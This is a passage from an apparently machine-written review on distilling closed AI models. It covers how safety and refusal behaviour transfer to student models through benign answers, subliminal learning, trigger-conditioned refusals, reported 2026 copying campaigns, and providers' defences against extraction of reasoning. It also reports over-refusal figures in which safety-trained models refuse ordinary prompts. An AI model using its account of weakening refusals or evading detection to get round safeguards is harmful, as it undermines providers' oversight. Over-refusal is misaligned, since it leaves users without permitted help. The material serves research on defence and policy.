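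Zhang and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that many of o1-mini's replies were "boundary" examples, which handle a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing to discuss it. Some prompts invited such replies, including questions about controversial history and multiple-choice questions about safe behaviour. Another model classed 33% of the replies as boundary examples and 57% as simple refusals. The second explanation is that distillation amplifies the target's few safety failures. The third is that training on a narrow task makes a model forget other things it learned.

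The second experiment favours the first explanation. With only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before any training, and Gemma lost much less safety. Mathematics scores still fell about as much as before. If general forgetting had caused the loss of safety, safety should have fallen along with those scores. But the filtering also left fewer examples, and a fair test would remove the same number at random. There is no comparable test of the idea that distillation amplifies the target's failures.

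Other experiments show that safety examples can help a lot, but the results vary. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 20% instead of 32%, still well above the 5.5% before fine-tuning. Using 1,000 examples did no better. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that in work from 2023, models often replied safely to about 95% of toxic prompts when refusals made up about 5% of the training data. Those models had only been pretrained, so they had no earlier refusals to lose.

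The choice of examples seems to matter more than their number. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on seven ordinary tasks with an extra 1% of safety data. The average rate of compliance with harmful requests was 59% when they chose the safety examples at random, and 14% when they chose those where the model's own reply was furthest from a refusal. In a simpler test where every safety example had the same one-sentence refusal, examples the model had previously got wrong still protected it better than those it already refused. So a target's refusals are most useful to a copier where the starting model would have complied.

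Even good safety examples may protect only against requests like those they cover. Lyu and colleagues almost eliminated harmful replies on standard benchmarks by adding safety examples similar in style to the benchmark requests. They then wrote 100 harmful requests mixed with mathematics problems. The original model refused nearly all of them, but after training on mathematics it answered many, even with the safety examples included.

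The order of training matters too. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o reduced its harmful-compliance rate to 0%. A closed model's refusals can therefore make an open model safer, at least if they are explicit. But full fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then raised the rate to 60%, so a copier who taught the refusals first and the benign answers afterwards could lose most of the benefit.

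Training a model on simple refusals may also make it refuse harmless requests. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), safety training left an 8-billion-parameter model refusing about a third of ordinary benign prompts. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts that resembled attacks to the training data cut this to between 14% and 17%, and raised harmful compliance on one benchmark only from 2% to 5%. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that training on reasons for declining causes fewer mistaken refusals than training on refusal statements, with 256 to 2,048 safety examples. The simple refusals that worked best for Zhang, Liu and colleagues may therefore make a surrogate stricter than its target.

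Repairing a surrogate with purpose-written refusals may make it safe, but the surrogate then learns the writer's view of what to refuse. To learn which requests the target refuses, the surrogate needs the target's own replies, both to requests the target refuses and to requests it answers, including those it answers cautiously. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had to remove these boundary replies.

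## Which of the target's traits its benign answers carry

A target's answers to benign prompts may contain traces of how it would handle a harmful request. To test which traits a student model can pick up from such traces, researchers give a teacher model a known trait, train the student on the teacher's answers unrelated to that trait, and check whether the student has it.

### Subliminal learning

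In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from teacher to student even when the answers consist only of numbers. They called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the original experiment, which works as follows:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt such as "You love owls."
2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, it might answer 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.
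3. Throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining prompts and answers. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but doesn't get the system prompt.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal, but the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that favored cats. A student trained with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3% of the time.

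Whether a trait passes to the student also depends on which model the student is. Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student need to start from the same model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) mention in *Beyond Owls* that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for this condition. They averaged a model's activations over many number prompts, once with the system prompt about the animal and once with a neutral one, and took the difference:

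v = (average with "You love cats") − (average with a neutral system prompt).

The vector v is a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Adding v had much the same effect as the system prompt. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, although the student had never seen the system prompt. A control student, trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, showed hardly any such shift. Removing v from the teacher while it wrote the numbers left students with almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference.

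Adding v makes a model more likely to mention cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. The student is exposed only to the effect on numbers, which is an accident of that model's weights. Because the student started with the same weights, shifting along v is a simple way for it to match the numbers, and this shift also produces the preference for cats. In a different model, the direction for cats affects numbers in some other way, so matching the same numbers doesn't produce the preference. Blank and colleagues found some support for this: trait directions from OLMo, an open model, made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written.

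The refusal direction is also a difference between two averages of a model's activations. If a student can learn v from lists of numbers, it might learn a change along the refusal direction from answers about cooking or travel.

### Teachers with weakened refusals

König and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They calculated each model's refusal direction r from 148 harmful and 165 harmless prompts. They then changed the activations h in eight of the model's layers while it was writing:

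h′ = h + αr.

A negative α makes the model refuse less. The team used five values, from −0.05 to −0.25, to make five weakened teachers from each model, and kept the intact model as a control. They trained a separate student on each teacher's answers to at most 1,000 benign prompts. Every student started as the intact version of its teacher.

The transfer ratio expresses how much of the teacher's change reached the student. If U is the percentage of harmful prompts that get an unsafe reply, then

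τ = (U for the weakened teacher's student − U for the intact teacher's student) / (U for the weakened teacher − U for the intact teacher).

A ratio of 0 means that nothing passed to the student, and 1 means that the whole change did. The most strongly weakened Qwen teacher gave unsafe replies to 92% of the harmful prompts, compared with 4% for the intact one. Their students did so for 60% and 6%. The ratio is therefore

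τ = (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 54 / 88 = 0.61.

The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies at each strength. It leaves out −0.05 because that strength hardly changed the teachers, which makes its ratios meaningless.

| α | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | τ | Llama teacher | Llama student | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (intact) | 4 | 6 | | 1 | 2 | |
| −0.10 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 | 14 | 1 | −0.08 |
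| −0.15 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 | 45 | 5 | 0.07 |
| −0.20 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 | 94 | 25 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 | 97 | 33 | 0.32 |

Qwen's students became steadily less safe as their teachers became less safe. Llama's students stayed almost as safe as the control until their teacher was unsafe on nearly every prompt, then abruptly became less safe. König and colleagues call this a threshold and suggest that Llama's stronger safety training resists the signal in the teacher's answers up to a point.

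A simpler explanation of the same numbers is that each student acquires a roughly constant fraction of its teacher's shift along the refusal direction. The Qwen student at −0.25 was about as unsafe as the Qwen teacher at −0.15, and the student at −0.15 was about as unsafe as the teacher at −0.10, as if the students had acquired roughly 60 to 70% of the shift. Llama's results fit a student that acquires about half of the shift at every strength. Half of a small shift has very little effect on Llama, because even the teacher was unsafe on only 14% of prompts at −0.10. On this reading, the threshold comes from how suddenly Llama stops refusing as the shift grows, and not from a special barrier in the student. With only 100 test prompts, the data can't settle which explanation is right, but this one fits well with Blank and colleagues' findings on steering vectors.

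The comparison with students of intact teachers makes this experiment convincing, since training on any benign answers can weaken refusals. But those students stayed close to their teachers' refusal rates because they started as the same models, so the benign answers didn't have to teach them to refuse. König and colleagues measured how much a student's refusals weaken when its teacher's have weakened. Whether a permissive student would become stricter by learning from a strict teacher's benign answers is a separate question, and it matters more to a copier whose target refuses more than the starting model does.

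It is also unclear what the students picked up. Some of the loss could come from training on the output of a disturbed model, whatever the disturbance was. König and colleagues say a future experiment should control for this by including teachers altered along random directions. The concern applies particularly to the most altered Llama teacher, since 19% of its replies to the harmful prompts were broken text. At −0.20 only 1% were, and the student still gave unsafe replies to 25% of the prompts.

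Surprisingly, 1,000 examples were also enough here, while demonstrations of the effect usually need tens of thousands, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). Ordinary prose can reveal far more about a teacher than a list of numbers can. For example, a teacher with weakened refusals may give fewer warnings or agree to requests more eagerly. If so, part of what the student learned was visible in the text, and a student from another model family could in principle learn it too.

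### Attitudes to risk in students from other families

A person copying a closed model usually has to start from a different model, so experiments matter most when the teacher and student differ. Tang and Yen ran several such experiments. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios with opposite endings. In one scenario, a planned change carries a 2% chance of injury. The harm-avoiding version learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, while the harm-accepting version learned to treat 2% as low enough to go ahead.

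Both versions and the unmodified model then wrote worked solutions to science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, and used only correct answers for training. The three students were Qwen2.5-7B, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Mistral's Ministral-8B, all of which already followed instructions.

The test was ManagerBench, in which a model runs an operation and has to choose between its goal and people's safety. In one case, a delivery company can halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each student chose to avoid harm.

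| Student | Before training | After unmodified teacher | After harm-accepting teacher | After harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.0 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.0 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |

The teachers were 31 points apart, at 25% and 56%, so most of the difference reached two of the students. Tang and Yen call this imprinting. Qwen2.5-7B showed the largest gap, but it is an older model from the same developer as the teacher, so Granite is a better example of transfer between families. When Tang and Yen repeated the training with other random seeds, the gap ranged from 19 to 28 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 17 to 23 for Granite.

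Two students can differ greatly even when one has barely changed from its starting model. Granite avoided harm slightly more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than before any training. Learning from the unmodified teacher raised its rate of avoiding harm much further, by about 20 points. Someone who compared only the starting model with the harm-accepting teacher's student would have concluded that this teacher had done no damage.

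The effect was also weaker with another teacher. Tang and Yen made the same two versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, which differed by 27 points. The gap between the two versions' students was 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6 for Ministral-8B and less than 1 for Granite. Ministral-8B comes from the same company as this teacher, so a shared developer evidently isn't enough for strong transfer. The paper doesn't explain why the two teachers gave such different results.

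### Where the signal sits in the answers

A worked solution to a physics problem doesn't discuss whether to risk injuring pedestrians, so it isn't obvious how it could pass on an attitude to risk. Tang and Yen looked for the signal in what Simon Schrodi and colleagues had called divergence tokens. At each position in a response, they gave both teachers the same preceding text and recorded each teacher's most likely next token. The token in the response is a divergence token if the teacher that generated the response predicts it and the other teacher doesn't.

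Only about 2% of positions were divergence tokens. Most were ordinary words, punctuation or formatting, and none of the 40 most frequent for either teacher related to harm or safety. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's responses, but never in the other teacher's. A person checking the data for dangerous content would have no reason to remove these tokens.

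To test whether these positions carry the trait, Tang and Yen left them out of the training loss. The tokens stayed in the student's context, but the student wasn't trained to produce them. As a control, they trained other students with the same number of randomly chosen positions left out of the loss.

Leaving out the divergence tokens reduced the gap from 23.5 to 9.5 points (59%) for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 points (29%) for Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving out random positions made little difference to Qwen2.5-7B and slightly widened the gap for Granite. The Granite result is convincing because 9.5 is well below the gap in any run with a different seed. The Qwen2.5-7B result is less convincing because one of its ordinary repeats had a gap of only 18.7 points. In the earlier work on lists of numbers, removing divergence tokens stopped most of the transfer, so ordinary prose seems to carry traits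 in other ways too.

Paraphrasing didn't remove the signal either. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained students rewrite the teachers' responses, then trained students on the rewritten versions. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student remained the more cautious. The gap ranged from under 4 points in one combination to over 26 in another. Rewriting keeps the argument of a solution but changes much of the wording, so at least some of the trait probably lies in the content of the teachers' responses.

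Feng and colleagues review research on "phantom transfer", in which a teacher model with a preference for a country such as the United Kingdom answers ordinary instructions, and filters remove every answer that refers to that country. The preference can still pass to students from other model families. Follow-up studies found that human readers and language models could often detect faint hints of the preference in the filtered answers, and attributed the transfer between models to those hints. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes transfer as most consistent between copies of one model, but possible between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

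Traits therefore probably pass from the target to the student by two routes. The first depends on incidental features of a particular model's weights and works even when the answers are only numbers, but only if the student shares those weights. The second depends on the meaning of the answers, so any student that understands the text can learn from it. Only the second matters for copying a closed model, because the copier doesn't have the model's weights.

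### Refusals in the imprinting experiment

The harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers barely differed in what they refused, so comparing their students can't show whether students learn a teacher's refusal behavior from benign answers. The two unmodified teachers are more useful to compare, because Mistral-Small complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench far more often than Qwen3-32B did. If benign answers carried this difference, Mistral-Small's students should also comply more often than Qwen3-32B's. The table shows harmful-compliance rates in percent, as scored by each benchmark's own judge model.

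| Model | SORRY-Bench: before training | After Qwen3-32B | After Mistral-Small | HarmBench: before training | After Qwen3-32B | After Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | | 29.1 | 54.3 | | 4.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 48.9 | 44.1 | 12.5 | 21.0 | 26.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 32.7 | 24.5 | 25.0 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 68.0 | 57.7 | 67.5 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 43.5 |

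On SORRY-Bench, the teachers were 25 points apart. The Granite students differed by only half a point, and the Qwen2.5-7B students differed by 5 points in the opposite direction from their teachers. For these two models, the starting model predicted the outcome better than the teacher did. Whichever teacher they learned from, Qwen2.5-7B became more compliant and Granite became less compliant. Only the Ministral-8B students reflected their teachers' difference on both benchmarks, with gaps of about 10 and 12 points.

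This comparison is rougher than the one by König and colleagues because the two teachers differ in many ways besides refusing, each combination was trained only once, and the two sets of answers may not cover the same questions. But it is closer to a copier's situation, and in this comparison the target's refusals had at most a weak and inconsistent influence.

After later training, two students also complied with harmful requests equally rarely but differed in their willingness to accept risk. Tang and Yen trained two Granite students, one from the unmodified Qwen teacher and one from the harm-accepting version, to prefer safer replies to general safety prompts. Both then complied with only 0.5% of HarmBench requests. On ManagerBench, however, the student of the unmodified teacher avoided harm 73% of the time and the other student 66%.

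### Refusals that depend on a trigger

The traits so far have been general tendencies that could influence almost any answer. Mansurov and colleagues instead studied a narrow rule, which was to refuse when a certain trigger appears in the prompt and otherwise behave normally. They taught each teacher this rule with about 1,000 examples. In half of these, they inserted the trigger into an ordinary instruction and made the answer a one-sentence refusal, which was always the same. One trigger was a made-up word and two were five-digit numbers. The fourth was three common words, "name", "difference" and "many", scattered through the prompt.

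The teachers then answered 3,000 ordinary questions from Dolly. Some students learned from the text of the answers and others from the teacher's probabilities for the same answers. The table shows the percentage of prompts containing the three-word trigger that each model refused, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

| Student | Teacher | Student before training | After text | After probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
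| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 100.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 100.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |

Students trained on text alone did not learn the rule, even the two that had started as the same model as their teacher. The other triggers gave the same result. Students refused at most 2.5% of the time after training on text, and between 6.5% and 46% of the time after training on probabilities.

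The teacher's probabilities can show that a refusal was possible even when it wrote something else. The complete trigger would almost never occur in Dolly, but "name" and "many" are common there, and each may have slightly raised the teacher's probability of refusing. That would explain why the three-word trigger transferred better than the others.

The text students could learn other things from their teachers. In a parallel experiment, Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, and had them answer Dolly questions as before. Training on these answers raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on new ARC questions from 50% to 57%. Training on an ordinary teacher's answers resulted in 49%.

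Even so, the training method may partly explain why the trigger did not transfer. Mansurov and colleagues used full fine-tuning on 3,000 examples, mostly with a single run for each setting. Feng and colleagues found almost no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning until they used far more data. With 500,000 lists of numbers, every kind of student they tested, including fully fine-tuned ones, acquired the preference for cats. Repeating a small set of examples many times did not make up for the lack of new ones. Feng and colleagues also chose the learning rate that brought out the trait most strongly, so an ordinary copier should expect less transfer than they got. But copiers often use LoRA, which favours transfer.

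Dubiński and colleagues show that text alone can carry a conditional rule if there is enough of it. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on 90,000 of its number lists, along with the teacher's probabilities, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never on prompts with men's names. A student trained only on the text of 4.5 million lists from a somewhat different teacher first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17% and was 8.5% at the end of training.

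This is far more than the tens of thousands of answers that copiers typically collect. The student and teacher also started from the same model. But the teacher's answers were lists of numbers, and natural answers might convey a rule in fewer examples.

### Overall strictness and particular rules

König and colleagues found that changes in refusal pass through benign text, but Mansurov and colleagues found that a refusal rule doesn't. The results probably differ mainly because the teachers behaved differently while writing the benign answers. König's team shifted the activations on every prompt, so all 1,000 answers came from the weakened model. The teachers with triggers behaved almost normally unless the trigger was present, so their ordinary answers contained very little for a student to learn.

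Ordinary refusal resembles a trigger in that it depends on a condition, a harmful request, that benign prompts don't meet. Real targets that differ in what they refuse may therefore be in the same state on a harmless prompt, which makes the experiment by König and colleagues an easier test than real targets would be.

But the trigger was an arbitrary five-digit number that no student would have associated with refusing before training on the teacher's answers, so a student would have needed to learn the condition as well as the response. Harmful requests are different, because an instruction-tuned starting model can already recognise many of them and already refuses some. A small change in how readily it refuses could affect its replies to all the requests it recognises as harmful, which is much less to learn than a new rule. Refusals also come in degrees. A strict target hedges and adds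 warnings on prompts near the boundary, and those are visible in benign answers, whereas a trigger is either present or absent. Cui and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, which suggests that strictness is partly a general tendency.

A target's benign answers are more likely to reflect its overall strictness than its particular policies. If a provider has trained its model to refuse questions about one class of chemicals, or to accept a request from a nurse that it would refuse from someone else, that policy works much more like a trigger. A surrogate's training set of cooking and history questions would contain hardly any evidence of it.

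Experiments with abilities show a similar divide between broad and specific traits. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to imitate a small, randomly generated neural network that maps four numbers to four others. They then took the teacher's answers to other prompts and removed everything related to the task. A student trained on the remaining text learned to reply with four numbers every time, which the starting model almost never did, but its predictions were no better than always giving the average. Only the students that saw the teacher's probabilities learned part of the network's function.

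A shared starting model matters here too. In another of their experiments, the teacher had learned to count letters in a phrase, and the students learned from 11,000 of its answers to unrelated instructions. A student that shared the teacher's starting model improved from 27% to 44% accuracy, and to 60% when both teacher and student had adapters only on their attention layers. Nemotron, a model from another developer, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control, but it reached 81% when the team trained it directly on letter counting.

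Attitudes to risk passed between models from different developers, but letter counting didn't. This would make sense if transfer between model families depends on what the answers mean. An answer about something else contains no sign of skill at counting letters that a different model could interpret. A tendency to play down or stress risks could affect which considerations a teacher mentions and how it weighs them, even in a science answer. General caution about harmful requests is probably more like attitudes to risk, but the mixed results for students of Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small suggest that whatever passes is weak compared with the starting model's existing tendency to refuse.

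A more direct test would combine König and colleagues' pairs of teachers, which differ mainly in how readily they refuse, with students from other families and a control for random changes to the teacher. It would also include students that start out more permissive than the teacher, to test whether benign answers can add refusals as well as remove them.

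## How providers detect and limit copying

Jahan and Sun built their surrogate from 25,000 answers. The largest copying campaign that a provider has reported involved 151 million exchanges, about 6,000 times as many. Providers have designed their defences mainly against campaigns on that scale, so a defence can work well against those campaigns and still do little to stop someone from building a surrogate with 25,000 answers.

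### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns mainly targeted Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using software tools. Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies, evidence that outsiders can't examine. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

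Anthropic's later accusations centred on Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in June. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that the figure had grown to 151 million by September. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added. The radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported that Anthropic had counted seven Chinese laboratories in all, including Xiaomi.

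On 30 September, OpenAI described a smaller and more specialised campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The campaign involved attempts to extract "protected reasoning", the record a model keeps while working through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but cited no technical evidence for this.

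| Accuser | Accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | not given | over 16 million | about 24,000 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | Lawfare |
| Anthropic | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak | The Jerusalem Post |
| OpenAI | Moonshot (in part) | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | Johnson |

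In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until that September. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but not for R1, which came out in January 2025. The error doesn't undermine the main accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's account of which models' answers were used to train which DeepSeek models.

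### How much copying explains

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Distillation is a standard technique, but that doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek responded to an earlier version of the accusation in its 2025 R1 paper in *Nature*. It wrote that it had not deliberately included synthetic data when pretraining the underlying model, although some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This statement covers only pretraining and predates Anthropic's accusations. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply.

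The parties also disagree about how much difference the copying made. The US agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", and say DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. The American think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each new generation of US models. Reuters's sources were also split. An unnamed US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models is narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

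Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* predicts that the DeepSeek traffic Anthropic reported would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, and suggests that a small team was responsible for it. It describes Moonshot's and MiniMax's use of Claude as much broader.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek's traffic was less than 1% of the total that Anthropic reported in February, but *s1* got strong results with only 1,000 carefully chosen reasoning traces. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that it valued the data highly. None of this shows how good the Chinese models would have been without the data. Only the companies themselves could find out, by retraining one of the models without it.

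The word "distillation" also covers several practices, and the estimates may not all refer to the same one. LawAI points out that it now includes using a frontier model to judge another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader in this way. A grader gives the student scores instead of answers to imitate, so a model trained with one isn't a surrogate in the sense that Jahan and Sun's model is. LawAI argues that policy should target illegitimate access to models, because broader rules against distillation could harm American developers.

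### Accounts and traffic

Providers look for copying in patterns across requests, since a single request often looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Many customers might send a similar prompt, but independent customers are unlikely to send variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts with coordinated timing. Anthropic uses classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" to recognise such patterns, and shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud companies.

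The volume from each account is a much less reliable signal. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges each. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, accounts averaged around 850 exchanges per day. In the campaign against OpenAI, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts over two days, an average of four each. A limit on each account's volume would easily catch the Alibaba traffic but not the OpenAI traffic, which stood out because the prompts followed a common pattern.

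Providers have reported how quickly they act more often than how much copying they catch. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article about Anthropic's October report, the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after they began. OpenAI first noticed low-level activity from a campaign on 1 July and says it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July, when the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. These figures cover only the copying that providers detected, so they can't show how much goes unnoticed.

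Measures against copying also burden honest customers. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudulent users exploited most. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for individual subscriptions with the throughput of a large business. A startup processing its whole archive in its first week could match both descriptions. 许 reports that Anthropic also gave up "meaningful" revenue on trillions of tokens by turning distillers away, and that the company sees this loss as a reason other providers might do nothing.

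Building a small surrogate takes much less traffic. König and colleagues used at most 1,000 benign prompts for each student, only about one and a half times as many as the average account sent in the February campaigns. Jahan and Sun sent 48,000, but these were ordinary medical questions from public datasets, which a hospital testing a medical model might also send. Traffic analysis may still detect a small project, especially if it repeats a known pattern, but the published results come from campaigns that were far larger or tried to extract hidden reasoning.

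### Hidden reasoning and final answers

In October, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggested a reduction of about 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, gives the underlying measure: distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer *reasoning tokens*. These are the same result, since a tenfold fall is a 90% reduction and a hundredfold fall is a 99% reduction. The result doesn't measure how many final answers distillers collect.

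OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a set of overlapping defences, with special attention to exact reasoning traces. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that when OpenAI's testers tried to extract protected reasoning in an internal test, they succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates come from chosen attacks in a laboratory, whereas Anthropic's figure estimates what real distillers obtained, so the two can't be compared directly.

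Anthropic and OpenAI protect reasoning first because a student model learns more from it. 许 reports an Anthropic experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%. O'Shei describes a similar OpenAI finding for coding and defensive security work, in which students trained on exact reasoning traces did better than those trained on summaries, both after fine-tuning and after a little reinforcement learning.

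An 8.6-point difference is large for this kind of test, but the student trained on summaries still scored nearly 90% as high as the one trained on full reasoning. It isn't clear how much either student gained from Claude's outputs, because 许 gives no score for the starting model. For most surrogates, the relevant comparison would be a third student trained only on final answers. Without those two baselines, the experiment shows that hiding the full reasoning makes copying less effective, but it doesn't show how much a student can still learn from the remaining text.

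Providers limit where a model's reasoning can be used. Anthropic encrypts the blocks that contain Claude's reasoning. According to an Anthropic support page, on several recent models only the account that created a block or a linked account can use it. This also protects privacy if someone shares a transcript by mistake. Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to check for attempts to extract reasoning. OpenAI uses classifiers too, and its API drops protected reasoning if the earlier part of the conversation has changed.

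Anthropic puts its classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%. That is low for each customer, but most of the requests it blocks could still be legitimate. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifier catches every one. Out of a million requests, it would block 100 extraction attempts and, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 legitimate requests. The true false positive rate may be well under 0.1%, and extraction attempts may be more common than in this example.

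A wrongly blocked customer may also have to pay. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) explains that customers can therefore pay for a request that gets no response from the model. Some developers have also had to update their software, but users of Anthropic's own applications don't need to change anything.

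O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning for a different reason. Someone running an automated agent can often see from its reasoning that it has begun to go wrong before it does any damage. O'Shei accepts that a model's reasoning isn't always reliable but thinks users who pay for it should be able to see it. The objection is strongest when an agent has a long task and access to important systems, because a summary of its reasoning might leave out a crucial step.

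None of this stops a customer from reading the model's answers, and benign-only distillation needs only those. Even if the 90 to 99% reduction applied to answers, a campaign of 16 million exchanges would still leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million, far more than Jahan and Sun used. A copier who wants a surrogate for studying refusals also may not need the target's best coding skills, so losing access to its reasoning would matter less.

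Withholding token probabilities made little difference to the copying of abilities in experiments by Krishna and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues. But it may make the copy less safe, because the refusals that Mansurov and colleagues planted reached student models through probabilities and hardly at all through text. Ordinary users also lose a way to check how certain the model was about each token.

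### Watermarks and altered answers

A provider can also change the answers themselves. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, which is too faint for a reader to notice but detectable by someone with the right key. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) describe a simple version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each token, a secret rule divides the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens. The program then raises the scores of the green ones slightly. To test a text of T tokens, the provider counts the green ones, G, and calculates

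z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. In a text without the watermark, z is usually close to zero. Suppose γ is one half and a 200-token answer has 130 green tokens instead of the expected 100. Then z is 4.2, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 texts.

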